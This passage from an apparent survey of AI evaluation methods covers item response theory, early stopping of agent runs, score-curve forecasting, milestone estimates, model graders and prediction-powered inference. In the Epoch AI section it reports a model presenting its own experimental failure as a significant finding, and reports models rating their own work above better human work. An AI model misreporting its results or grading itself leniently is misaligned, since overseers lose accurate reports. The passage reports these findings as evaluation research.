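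The task difficulties come from other agents' earlier results. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded successes and failures most probable, which it can do even if many agents skipped many tasks.

IRT also helps an evaluator decide which task to run next. The information from one attempt is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the agent's chance of solving the task. This is 0.25 for a task the agent has a 50% chance of solving and 0.0475 for one it has a 95% chance of solving, so one attempt at the first gives about as much information as five at the second.

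### Predicting results on tasks no agent has run

Ge and colleagues extended IRT to tasks without results. They first estimated difficulties from public results on four coding benchmarks, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a task's difficulty from its features. Some features are numbers that an open-weight model produces when it processes the task's text. Others are a language model's ratings on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires and how easy the result is to check. The language model bases its ratings on the task description, code repository, tests and reference solution.

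Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into one number for the model and one for the harness. If a model's ability is 1.2 and a harness adds 0.3, the agent's ability is 1.5. They can therefore make predictions for an untested combination, as long as the model and the harness each appear in the earlier results.

The table shows how well the method predicted individual successes and failures. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The simple forecast uses only average success rates. The last column shows the AUC for IRT when it is given all the results, including those it predicts.

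| What is new | Benchmark | Simple forecast | Feature-based forecast | IRT with all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO (speeding up programs) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Combination of model and harness | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
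| Combination of model and harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The method works best for new combinations of known parts, but it can't predict how a newly released model will do, because that model has no ability estimate yet. Ge and colleagues describe the predicted difficulties for a new benchmark as a coarse first estimate. A good AUC also doesn't guarantee an accurate total score, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. A forecast could be 20 points too high for every task and have the same AUC.

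Reference solutions improved the predictions more on GSO than on SWE-bench Verified. Leaving them out of the ratings lowered the AUC from 0.774 to 0.728 on GSO and from 0.845 to 0.833 on SWE-bench Verified. To pass a GSO task, an agent's program must reach at least 95% of the speed of the expert's, so the expert's solution indicates how fast the program must be.

In a test with 30 held-out agents on SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues started from each agent's predicted ability and then chose the most informative tasks one by one. Before the first task, the average error in estimated ability was 0.79, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success into a prediction of 69%. Choosing tasks at random, without the predicted abilities, took about 10 attempts to reach the same accuracy. At $1.19 an attempt, starting from the predictions therefore saved about $12 per agent. After about 40 tasks,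 random selection was as accurate as their method.

### Estimating how long tasks take people

Human baselines are among the slowest parts of an evaluation to produce, and IRT offers a way to estimate them. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, use a version of the formula with an extra number for each task:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the task's difficulty, and $a$ sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If $a$ is near zero, weak and strong models do about equally well, so we learn little about a model's ability from its result.

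Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to results from METR's task suite, SWE-bench Verified, GDPval, the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and MLE-bench, which consists of machine-learning competitions. Only 51% of the possible combinations of model and task had a result. For METR's 170 tasks, they also had human completion times $h$, and these followed a simple rule:

$$\log h = \text{slope}\times b+\text{intercept}$$

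The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the human times. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. If a task of difficulty 0 took a person 10 minutes, a task of difficulty 3 would take about 115 minutes. An evaluator can use this rule to estimate human times for a new benchmark from models' results alone.

On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates rose steadily across the four time bands that human annotators had assigned, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. They matched the bands better than guesses that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded human time, but they explained only 45% of the variation. The fit is probably better on METR's tasks partly because their lengths vary so much, from single computer operations to research problems that take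 a working day. Liu and colleagues also had to leave out Cybench tasks that no model had solved, since failures alone can't show how hard a task is. The method therefore can't estimate human times for unsolved tasks, which matter most for future models.

When applied to the best model in each two-month period, the rule gives a 50% time horizon that doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. This validation is only partly independent because Liu and colleagues, who call it independent, used METR's human times to set the scale.

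### Stopping a run when the outcome is clear

An agent often keeps working long after it has solved the problem or lost any real chance of solving it. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-fixing run in which the agent made its only change to the source code, a correct one-line fix, at step 23, then kept testing for another 22 steps.

EarlyEval tries to recognize when a run's outcome is already predictable. After every step, one predictor estimates the probability that the run will succeed, and another the probability that it will fail. If either estimate reaches a set threshold, such as 95%, the evaluator stops the run and records the predicted result. The predictors are collections of decision trees that take less than a millisecond per step. They use the text of the run and measures of the agent's behavior, such as how often it repeats commands, how many error messages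 it gets and how long ago it last edited a file.

Shi and colleagues trained the predictors on earlier agents' runs on the same benchmark and tested them on agents they had left out. Many agents on TerminalBench share a model or a harness, so they also ran one experiment without any training runs that used the test agent's model, and another without any that used its harness. The table shows the thresholds they recommend, chosen to keep the average change in score to about 2 percentage points or less.

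| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95% | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar model | 90% | 25% | 43% | 2.1 |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar harness | 85% | 18% | 29% | 2.0 |
| Toolathlon (complex tool use) | 90% | 23% | 44% | 0.9 |

Input tokens fall by more than steps because the late steps resend the longest record. A lower threshold saves more but changes the scores more. On SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of 75% saved 63% of the steps and changed scores by 4.1 points on average.

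The rankings changed little, with a Spearman correlation between 0.959 and 0.994 with the full results. On TerminalBench and Toolathlon, these rankings use only the failure predictor, because the success predictor was unreliable on TerminalBench and almost never reached the threshold on Toolathlon. It is apparently easier to detect that an agent is going in circles than to judge whether its work is correct.

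Reference solutions helped the predictors only a little. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictors can compare the files, functions and tests an agent has touched with those in the reference solution. Removing this information reduced the steps saved from 26.0% to 24.7%, and the accuracy of the early verdicts from 95.0% to 93.9%. Removing the behavior counts instead reduced the steps saved to 16.4%. The comparison may help so little because it shows whether the agent is working in the right place, not whether its edit works.

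The errors vary by agent. On Toolathlon, early stopping lowered the scores of the three best models by 1.2 to 2.2 points, compared with 0.9 on average. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three lost 0.2 to 1.4 points, although the average score rose by 0.8. This is partly because strong agents have more successes to lose. But the predictors also learn to recognize failure from earlier agents' runs, so they may stop a new model's run after a mistake that it could have recovered from but its predecessors could not. Underestimating the strongest models is a particular problem for forecasters who are interested in them.

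Skipping a random third of the tasks is a simpler way to save a third of the cost. For a model that solves 70% of SWE-bench Verified, sampling theory gives an average error of about 1.1 points, the same as EarlyEval's. Shi and colleagues compared their predictors with other kinds of classifier but not with random skipping. Early stopping should have a clearer advantage on small benchmarks such as Toolathlon (108 tasks), where skipping a task reduces accuracy more. The two methods can also be combined. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for repeated tests during development and full runs for published scores.

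Cutting every run off at the same point is riskier because some agents make good use of extra time. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising agents' compute limit changes their measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve.

### Forecasting the second half of a long run

On some tasks, an agent's score keeps rising as it works, so an evaluator can stop the run early and extrapolate the rest of the score curve. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, has 134 such tasks, including scientific data analysis, large software projects, formal mathematics and games. The tasks took human experts 57.2 hours on average. Agents work on each one for at least 12 hours and can submit their work for scoring along the way.

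The average of the best scores so far closely follows a log-sigmoid curve:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the agent has worked, $S_{\max}$ is the score the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the curve reaches half that score, and $\beta$ sets the curve's steepness. The curve is the IRT curve with the logarithm of time in place of ability. With $S_{\max}=60$, $t_{\text{mid}}=2$ hours and $\beta=1$, the score is 30 after 2 hours, 45 after 6 and 51 after 12.

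The ByteDance team explains the S shape by assuming that solving one part of a task helps an agent solve others. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to solve. The explanation is plausible, but the formula fits the data only slightly better than three other S-shaped curves do. Its typical error was 0.390 points, compared with 0.398 to 0.404 for the others.

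The team tested the curve as a forecast by fitting it to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour run and predicting the rest. The typical error was below 1 point for all five models, but most of the improvement had already happened by the 6.5-hour mark.

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
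| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

The 6-hour scores would have underestimated the final scores by only 2.0 to 4.5 points. Two hours would have been enough to rank these five models, because their order never changed.

The curve also describes only the average of many tasks. On single tasks, scores often stay flat for hours and then jump. In one run, an agent trying to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal made 224 submissions. Only 27 of them raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point, and the largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours. A forecaster interested in one dangerous or valuable ability therefore can't rely on the smooth average. The team expects the curve to fail when tasks contain strong bottlenecks, or when progress starts at very different times on different tasks.

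The curve also fit longer runs of 28 and 72 hours well, but these covered fewer tasks and models. The team fitted those curves to the complete runs, so the fits don't show that data from the first few hours could have predicted the results on the third day.

### Multiplying the chances of separate stages

Extending a curve requires some early progress, which an agent may not make on a very hard task. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced this problem in their 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Their milestone method divides a task into stages that an agent has to complete in order. For each stage, the evaluators put the agent in a state where the earlier stages are already complete, often with the help of a human-written solution, and measure how often it passes. They then multiply the results:

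$$P(\text{task})=P(M_1)\times P(M_2\mid M_1)\times\dots\times P(M_n\mid M_{n-1})$$

where $P(M_2\mid M_1)$ is the chance of passing stage 2 after stage 1 is complete.

Suppose a task has five stages, and the agent passes each half the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, so ten full runs would all fail 73% of the time and give an estimate of zero. The evaluator could instead start the agent at each stage ten times, which takes about as much compute in total if the stages are equally long, and would typically produce about five successes per stage. Multiplying the five stage success rates estimates the full success rate with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for ten full runs. Prefix-conditioned pass@K also starts the agent partway through a task, but tests only the decisive step.

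In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks with known success rates. They chose tasks, mostly from GAIA, whose steps depend on one another, which should favor the method. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted some of the easier ones. The team ran each full task 100 times and each stage separately 100 times.

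The estimates were accurate when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right result at every stage, in order. The true rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. But when only the final answer had to be right, which is what usually matters, the method consistently underestimated the success rate, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

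The estimates were too low because agents could also reach the answer by skipping a stage or doing the stages in a different order, which the formula doesn't account for. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to be worse on more complex tasks. For example, someone debugging a large program can often start with any of several faults.

Restarting from a correct state can also make the estimate too high, because the agent doesn't have to deal with its own earlier mistakes. The effects of such mistakes lowered scores in ChainSWE. Højmark and colleagues reduced this problem by starting later stages from states the model itself had reached. With human-written starting states, the two errors could partly cancel or one could dominate, and the stage results alone aren't enough to tell which.

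### When the agent fails every attempt

If the agent never passes some stage, the simple product is zero, but that doesn't prove the agent can't do the task. In a DeepMind task that involved implementing a research paper, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at all four stages. DeepMind put an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete run would succeed.

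But an agent in the real world may get many tries. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses these 40 failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If the true chance of passing each stage were 8.8%, 40 failures in a row would happen one time in 40, so we can't confidently rule out that rate.

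The answer depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it has to pass four stages in a row, and the 1% limit holds for up to 185 attempts at individual stages. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, and the limit holds for up to 10 attempts. Both figures assume the agent never does better in real use than it did from the prepared states, and that no other route to the goal exists. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests don't check either assumption, and the experiment with GPT-4o gives good reason to doubt the second.

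### Counting an expert's help

For stages that the agent never passes, DeepMind used a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible continuations, and software sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks number $i$, the method counts this as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help and estimates the chance of success as

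$$P(\text{task})\approx\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

where $k$ is the number of steps and $i_j$ is the position of the expert's choice at step $j$. If the expert picks the first, third and first continuations in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or 1 in 48.

The formula penalizes even a step that needs no help, because the first position has a factor of 1/2. An agent that would almost certainly complete ten easy steps alone gets an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were too low on all their tasks and had little relation to the true success rates. The correct factor for a step would compare how often the model produces a given continuation by itself with how often that continuation appears when the expert chooses, which can't be determined from the continuation's position in a list.

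Expert best-of-N can still show where an agent gets stuck and bring out behavior that would rarely appear otherwise. But someone has to read several continuations at every step, which takes much more work than testing the stages automatically. When even the expert's help was not enough, DeepMind instead used the probability that the model gave to all the actions in a human-written solution. This is only a lower bound on the agent's chance of success, because it counts a single way of doing the task, and it may be many orders of magnitude too low.

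### Predicting which solution is worth running

Sometimes an agent's work takes much longer to test than to produce. A program that trains a machine-learning model takes minutes to write, but running it can take up to nine hours on MLE-bench. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model can tell from the code which of two such programs will score better.

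One study collected 895 programs written by AI agents for 26 tasks and paired them up, which gave 18,438 comparisons with known results. The predicting model saw the task, both programs and a written report on the data, which included warnings, for example that one category was much rarer than another. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Always choosing the more complex program gave 50.8%.

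In another experiment, on the full set of comparisons, accuracy was 56.7% with the code alone and 61.3% with the report. With a report on an unrelated dataset, accuracy was 56.8%, so the improvement came from the information about the data rather than from the longer prompt.

These predictions are too weak to replace the test. When DeepSeek ranked longer lists of programs, the Spearman correlation with the true order was only about 0.23. The task is hard partly because all the programs came from two agent systems, so many pairs differ only in details. Both prediction models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

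The predictions can still help decide what to run first, particularly since the models were more often right when they were more confident. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that writes several programs, discards those it predicts will do badly and runs the rest. It considered 3.2 times as many programs as an agent that ran everything, improved about six times as fast and finished with results 6% better. If a prediction is wrong, the agent only misses a good program or wastes a run, and the final score still comes from the real test.

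## Replacing expert graders with model graders

Running fewer tasks or stopping runs early leaves fewer answers to grade, but someone still has to grade them. On GDPval, experts need roughly 2,000 hours to grade one model. A model grader is a language model that grades answers in their place. It makes mistakes, so evaluators have to check its grades against those of experts, who disagree with each other too.

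### What goes in and what comes out

A model grader receives the task, the answer and a standard for judging it. If the standard is a reference answer, the grader decides whether the new answer agrees with it. This works best for short answers such as a number or a diagnosis. If the standard is a rubric, the grader decides whether the answer meets each item, and software adds up the points. A rubric for a legal memo might give 3 points for citing the right statute, 2 for noting a deadline and 1 for staying under two pages. A memo that meets every item except noting the deadline scores 4 out of 6, or 67%. In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers and picks the better one instead of giving a score.

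The research organization RAND compared five ways of presenting the same rubric to a model grader, including giving it the whole rubric at once and splitting the rubric into separate criteria. RAND used rubrics because earlier model graders were biased and often disagreed with experts, particularly in specialized scientific fields.

Experts still have to write the rubric or the reference answer, but only once per task. For its long-form science tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a program to score each model's instructions against guidance that experts wrote in advance.

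### GDPval's automatic grader

OpenAI's grader for GDPval is based on GPT-5 and compares two pieces of work, one by the model being tested and one by a human professional. It also receives the request, the reference files and a rubric. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts write the rubrics and other experts from the same occupation review them. A language model then suggested improvements, and an expert checked every revision.

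To validate the grader, they compared its choices with those of human experts on the same work. Let $H$ be the expert's verdict, which is 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and let $G$ be the grader's verdict on the same scale. Agreement is the average of

$$1-|H-G|$$

so a tie against a clear preference counts as half agreement. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If experts preferred the model's work half the time and never declared a tie, guessing would give 50%. On that scale, the grader gets about three-quarters of the way from guessing to the level of a second expert.

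High agreement is easier to reach when the model being graded is weak. Experts rated GPT-4o's work better than the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human's work would usually agree with them without assessing the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that both kinds of agreement were highest for the less capable models.

An agreement rate also doesn't show how far off the final score is. Suppose two graders each disagree with the experts on 34 of 100 comparisons. A grader that errs 17 times in each direction gives the model the same win rate as the experts do, while one whose errors all favor the model gives it a win rate 34 points too high.

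OpenAI says the grader can't grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for example because they require internet access or a programming language other than Python.

### Grading one requirement at a time

Breaking a large judgment into small ones can make it easier for a grader. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce AI research papers from scratch, uses rubrics arranged as trees. The judge marks each of the smallest requirements as met or not, and the score is a weighted average of these marks. For each requirement, the judge sees the paper, the full rubric and only the ten submitted files that the judge ranked as most relevant, so it will miss errors in any other file.

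Grading one submission costs about $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. On JudgeEval, a set of submissions that people had already graded, this judge scored an F1 of 0.83. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's passes that are right with the share of true passes it finds. The 0.83 is hard to interpret without knowing how closely a second person would have matched the same grades.

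A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, costs about $10 per paper. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains that it checks whether the code implements the paper's methods but doesn't run the code or check the results. Suppose the code requirements have a weight of 3 and the results a weight of 1, and an agent meets two-thirds of the first and none of the second. Its full score is 50%, but its code-only score is 67%. As a proxy for the full benchmark, Code-Dev will therefore overrate agents whose code looks right but doesn't work.

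HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, also uses rubrics, and its standard grader is GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a newer grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 judgments of whether an answer met one of the benchmark's consensus criteria. Two to five physicians had already labeled each one. The paper scored the grader by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which penalizes a grader that marks every criterion as met. If 80 of 100 criteria are met, such a grader is right 80% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.44.

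Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. Gemma could score higher without being a better judge of medicine, because a grader that gives the most common opinion can match individual physicians better than they match each other. When three physicians split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, while a grader that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three physicians.

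Good agreement did not make scores from different graders interchangeable either. *MeditronFO* compared Gemma's grades for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with the grades OpenAI published.

| Version of HealthBench | Gemma's grade compared with OpenAI's |
|---|---|
| Full | 6.9 points higher |
| Hard | 11.6 points higher |
| Consensus | 6.4 points lower |

Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two teams generated the answers, but Gemma was also more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation. The physicians' labels cover only the consensus criteria, so the validation did not test the part of the rubric where the graders differed most clearly. A forecaster who combines HealthBench scores from several papers should first check that the papers used the same grader.

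### Judging research proposals

Rubrics help most when experts can say in advance what a good answer contains, which they often can't do for a research proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, estimated agreement between researchers was 53%. Some of the disagreement had simple causes, such as a researcher misreading a proposal. Among revised preferences that a researcher held with strong reported confidence, estimated agreement was 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated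 agreement of 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks. Each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was fairly clearly worse than the researchers but may have done no better than chance. Baig and colleagues caution that the small number of pairs makes it hard to rank the models.

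The 77% is an approximation because it comes from drawing one researcher's score for each proposal, often from different people. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures apply only to pairs that the researchers found relatively easy, since the filtering removed the close calls.

Fable 5 did better (69%) on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used few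 tokens and no web search.

### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

Epoch AI avoids model graders when it tests models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the work by the standard it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They add that the same work from a person would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

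A grader has to detect when a result comes from a mistake in the experiment. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader that checked only for a clear finding and supporting data would have passed the report.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models, again grading by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although they roughly tie on the ECI. The comparison covers few tasks from one employer, but it suggests that hand grading can reveal differences that do not show up in a combined benchmark score.

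In the November round, models also rated their own output above better human work. A model that applies the wrong standard for chart clarity will make a cluttered chart and then rate it highly by the same standard. Its scores would therefore be too high on the tasks where it most needs improvement.

Other evidence on this bias is mixed. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased toward their own work and sometimes more so. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favored short stories from their own model family only slightly. The size of the bias probably depends on the kind of work and on what the grader compares it with. Using a grader from another developer removes the most direct form of the bias, but models from different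 developers can still miss the same errors.

### Stronger models and older graders

Validation measures a grader's accuracy on answers from the models available at the time. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, and an older grader may miss the subtle ones that remain. It may also reject a correct answer that uses a method it can't follow.

Let $\theta$ be the share of a model's answers that experts would pass, $s$ the chance that the grader passes a good answer, and $f$ the chance that it passes a bad one. The grader's pass rate is

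$$p=\theta s+(1-\theta)f$$

A model grader can exaggerate or understate progress if its error rates differ between the models it grades. Suppose experts would pass 40% of an older model's answers, and the grader passes 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. It reports a pass rate of 48%. Experts would pass 60% of a newer model's answers, but the bad ones are more convincing, and the grader passes half of them. If it still passes 90% of the good answers, it reports 74%, and the 20-point improvement looks like 26 points. If it passes only 70% of the good answers, it reports 62%, and the improvement looks like 14 points.

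In GDPval, the automatic grader agreed less with experts when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues suspect self-preference, since the grader is based on GPT-5. Experts also agreed less with each other about capable models, so some of the decline comes from the difficulty of comparing two good pieces of work. For other companies' models, the grader's agreement with experts was closer to the experts' agreement with each other, which fits self-preference better than a general inability to judge strong models.

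A rubric gives some protection against a grader's lack of expertise. A grader that couldn't have worked out the right drug dose can still check whether an answer contains the dose that an expert wrote down. But the rubric covers only what its writer anticipated, and strong models may make other mistakes.

Evaluators can also switch to a newer grader, but the HealthBench comparison suggests this may move scores by 6 to 12 points. To keep a trend consistent, they would need to save the older models' answers and regrade them with the new grader. They would also need to validate the new grader against expert marks on recent answers.

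### Correcting a grader with expert marks

Evaluators don't necessarily need an unbiased grader. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends accepting that model graders are biased and correcting for it. The method, prediction-powered inference, comes from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. The evaluator has the grader mark a large set of answers and has both the grader and the experts mark a small one. The small set shows how far off the grader is on average, and the evaluator subtracts that error from the grader's result on the large set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula as

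$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the grader's pass rate on the large set, $m$ is the number of answers in the small set, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the grader's and the expert's marks for answer $j$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Suppose a model grader passes 62% of 1,000 answers. On another 100 answers, which experts also mark, the grader passes 60% and the experts pass 50%. The grader's pass rate is 10 points too high on those 100, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 is 62 − 10 = 52%. Equivalently, we can start with the experts' 50% and add 2 points, because the grader's pass rate is 2 points higher on the large set than on the small one.

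The correction assumes the small set is a random sample of the same kind of answers as the large one. Both sets should come from the same model and mix of tasks, and the grader must use the same settings throughout. In the earlier example, the grader scored the older model 8 points too high and the newer one 14 points too high. Using the older model's correction would give the newer model 66% instead of 60%. A forecaster therefore needs some new expert marks for every model. The method also treats the experts' marks as correct, so it removes the grader's bias but not any bias the experts share.

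How much expert time the method saves depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree about single answers. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{d-b^2}{m}$$

where $n$ is the size of the large set, $d$ is the rate of disagreement and $b$ is the grader's average error. In the example, $b$ is 0.10. Say the grader passes 12 of the 100 answers that experts fail, and fails 2 that they pass, so $d$ is 0.14. The standard error is then 3.9 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 expert marks alone. Experts would have to mark about 163 answers to do as well without the grader. Grading many more answers automatically would help only a little, because even an unlimited number leaves a standard error of 3.6 points.

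A poor grader can make the estimate less precise. If it wrongly passes 20 answers and wrongly fails 10, its average error is still 10 points and the estimate is still 52%, but the standard error rises to 5.6 points, which is higher than if the evaluator had ignored the grader. PPI++, a refinement cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), avoids this by giving less weight to a less accurate grader. With the best weight, the adjustment in this case shrinks from 2 points to about 0.8, and the standard error falls to 4.6 points.

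The table shows the largest possible saving, with the best weight and unlimited automatic grading, in the simple case where the experts and the grader each pass half of the answers. If they agree on a fraction $a$ of the answers, the saving is $(2a-1)^2$.

| Agreement between grader and experts | Largest saving in expert marks |
|---|---|
| 66% | 10% |
| 71% | 18% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 81% |

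The measured reduction in expert marks can also be modest. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports that on one group of tasks, earlier versions of the method narrowed the confidence interval to 91 to 93% of its usual width, and a new version narrowed it to 85%. Because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of marks, narrowing it to 85% is equivalent to needing about 28% fewer marks.

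GDPval's grader agrees with experts about 66% of the time, so in this simple case the correction would save at most about a tenth of the expert marks, or roughly 200 of the 2,000 hours per model. Even a grader that agreed with experts as often as they agree with each other would save less than a fifth. The correction saves far more on work where experts mostly agree and the grader can learn to match them.

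## From proxy scores to forecasts of future models

All the proxies so far need a model to measure. Nobody can score next year's model on an expert solution or ask it a hundred questions, so a forecaster has to predict the proxy as well:

$$\hat y(t)=g(\hat x(t))$$

Here $\hat x(t)$ is the proxy's predicted value at date $t$, usually from extending a trend, and $g$ converts the proxy into a score on the full evaluation. The forecaster estimates $g$ from existing models that have both measurements. The forecast fails if the trend changes, or if the relationship between proxy and score is different for future models.

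### Six ways to forecast a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of this method, each starting from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two versions predict the benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, then use it to predict the benchmark score. That measure is either PC-1, the first principal component that Ruan and colleagues extracted from benchmark scores, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model with a 100-point Elo lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

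The version that goes from release date $t$ through Elo rating $z$ to benchmark score $\hat y$ uses a straight line and then an S-shaped curve:

$$z=a+bt,\qquad \hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+vz)}}$$

Pimpale and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted $u$ and $v$ to all the models, assuming that ability and score are related in the same way at every level.

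Suppose the best Elo rating is 1300 and rises by 100 points a year, and the curve gives a score of 50% at 1300, with $u+vz$ growing by 1 for every 100 points. The forecast score is then 73% after one year and 88% after two. An error in the Elo forecast changes the predicted score much more in the middle of the curve than near the top. If the Elo forecast is 50 points too high, the predicted score is 62% when the true score is 50%, and 97% when the true score is 95%.

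Substituting the first formula into the second gives an S-curve in $t$, the same form that the direct method fits, so Elo doesn't make the forecast more flexible. Its advantage is that weak and old models can help determine the curve's shape, although they provide no information about the current frontier.

To test the six versions, the team sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They then used each version to predict the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for frontier models on six benchmarks, in percentage points.

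| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date may predict well because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, the second-best combination, for their actual forecasts because developers no longer publish training compute and many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. The backtest supports that choice only modestly, since some of its test periods lasted just two months and all six benchmarks consist of static questions, while the forecasts are about agents up to two years ahead.

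### The forecasts for January 2026

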